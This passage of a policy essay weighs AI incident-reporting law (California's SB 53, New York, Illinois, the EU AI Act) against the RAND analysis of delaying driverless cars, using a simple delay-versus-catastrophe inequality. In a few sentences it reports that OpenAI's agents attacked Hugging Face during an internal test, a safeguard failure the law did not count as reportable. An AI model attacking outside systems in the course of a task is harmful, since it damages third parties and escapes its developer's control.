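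The emergency office defended the result by saying that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for ordinary breaches, but such a near miss is the most useful thing a regulator could learn about, because it reveals a failed safeguard before anyone is hurt. As Arnold and Llerena argue, reports are meant to provide the information that would show how serious an incident was, so the law should not make companies prove an incident is serious before they report it.

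The public will learn little even from the reports that companies do file. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, and the state will publish only anonymized annual summaries, beginning by January 1, 2027. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months by default, but the clause quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule.

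Driverless-car companies face stricter rules. They must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, and outsiders can read the reports. But neither set of rules requires companies to publish how much their systems are used, such as miles driven or tasks carried out, so readers cannot tell from incident counts alone which company is more careless.

SB 53's supporters did not expect it to settle these questions. The law follows the principle of "trust but verify" from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe it as a way to produce evidence for later laws. They see a dilemma, since early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people unprotected. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a passage in which the California report warned that "transparency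 alone is insufficient", citing how tobacco companies had distorted public understanding.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

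On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations that would close several of the gaps. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and wider incident reporting. State officials could also order an emergency shutdown. Johnson (2026) reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that this power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself. These are legislative proposals, and until lawmakers pass them, no California law requires an AI developer to undergo an audit.

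### Other states and Europe

New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). They define a critical safety incident in the same way, so they share the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. By June, Congress had stalled on a federal law (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). That month, House members of both parties proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). As of September, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law.

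The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce any risks that could spread widely through society, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

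For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. In the invented example, making false promises costly raised belief from 31 to 58 percent, so the European rules could eventually make developers' safety statements considerably more believable. That depends on whether the Commission uses its powers, which it has had for only four months. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with non-EU countries that sign an agreement, which could give American officials facts that their own laws don't require companies to provide.

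### Does demanding proof cost lives?

Gathering evidence takes time, and people go without the benefit while they wait. Nidhi Kalra, who had earlier calculated how many miles it would take to prove a driverless car safe, worked with David Groves to try to measure that loss. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarizes their study, which compared introducing driverless cars early and late across 500 possible futures.

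In one scenario that Kalra and Groves examined, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver. The cars improve until they are about 90 percent safer in 2035, account for 80 percent of all miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Adoption then takes 30 years instead of 40, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of their scenarios.

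The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that replacing the country's cars takes decades, so a late start does a great deal of harm. The second is that the cars improve by driving, so holding them back delays the improvement. Both are plausible, and Waymo's record on city streets supports the general idea that imperfect cars can save lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and said that he had no influence on the peer-reviewed report.

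But the argument begins with cars that are already safer than people, and a promise cannot establish that. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety. A rough calculation shows what it would take to detect a 10 percent improvement. If human drivers would have had $N$ crashes over a certain distance, chance alone makes the count vary by about $\sqrt{N}$. A 10 percent reduction stands out from chance, at the usual 95 percent level, when

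$$0.10\,N\approx 1.645\sqrt{N},\qquad N\approx 270.$$

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, it would take more than 22 billion miles to reach 270 deaths. At Waymo's human baseline of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, it would take about 72 million miles to reach 270 injury crashes, roughly a quarter of the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

A regulator that required proof about deaths before allowing any cars on the road would wait indefinitely, but it could get proof about injuries in a limited time. It could let a small fleet operate, require it to report crashes and miles, and allow it to grow as the evidence improved. Kalra thought the right answer lay between allowing cars barely better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones, because a backlash after a crash could halt the industry. What happened to Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023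 partly supports her view, though Waymo kept expanding.

A small fleet limits the harm a false safety promise can do. At its recent pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would have about 2.4 deaths. If its cars were twice as deadly as human drivers and nobody knew, a year of driving would cause about 2.4 additional deaths. Those deaths could not be undone, but the company could recall the cars or the state could ban them to prevent more.

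The argument for starting early depends on that second chance. Some possible harms from AI do not offer one, such as a pathogen that someone made with a model's help and that is already spreading. Let $b$ be the number of lives a model would save each year, $T$ the length of a delay in years, $H$ the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and $\Delta q$ the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of that catastrophe. Waiting saves more lives than it costs if

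$$\Delta q\,H > b\,T.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model would save 10,000 lives a year, the delay would last two years, and the catastrophe would kill 100 million people. Waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 5,000. With driverless cars, $H$ is small and a recall keeps it small, so starting is usually better by the same inequality.

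One weakness of the formula is that anyone can use it to justify stopping almost anything by imagining a large enough $H$. A skeptic is entitled to ask for a believable route to the catastrophe and a reason to think the delay would make it less likely. The delay would leave $\Delta q$ near zero if nobody used the two years to test the model or improve the safeguards. $\Delta q$ would also be small if a competitor released an equally dangerous model in the meantime, which is one of the better arguments for rules that bind every developer.

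Much of AI is closer to the cars. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the developer can learn of the mistake and correct the model for everyone, and demanding near-perfection would mostly deprive people of something useful. The case for requiring strong evidence beforehand is strongest where the developer could not reverse its decision, such as when it publishes a model's weights. Running a very capable model inside the company can also be irreversible, and holding back its release does not protect against harm from internal use, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal test.
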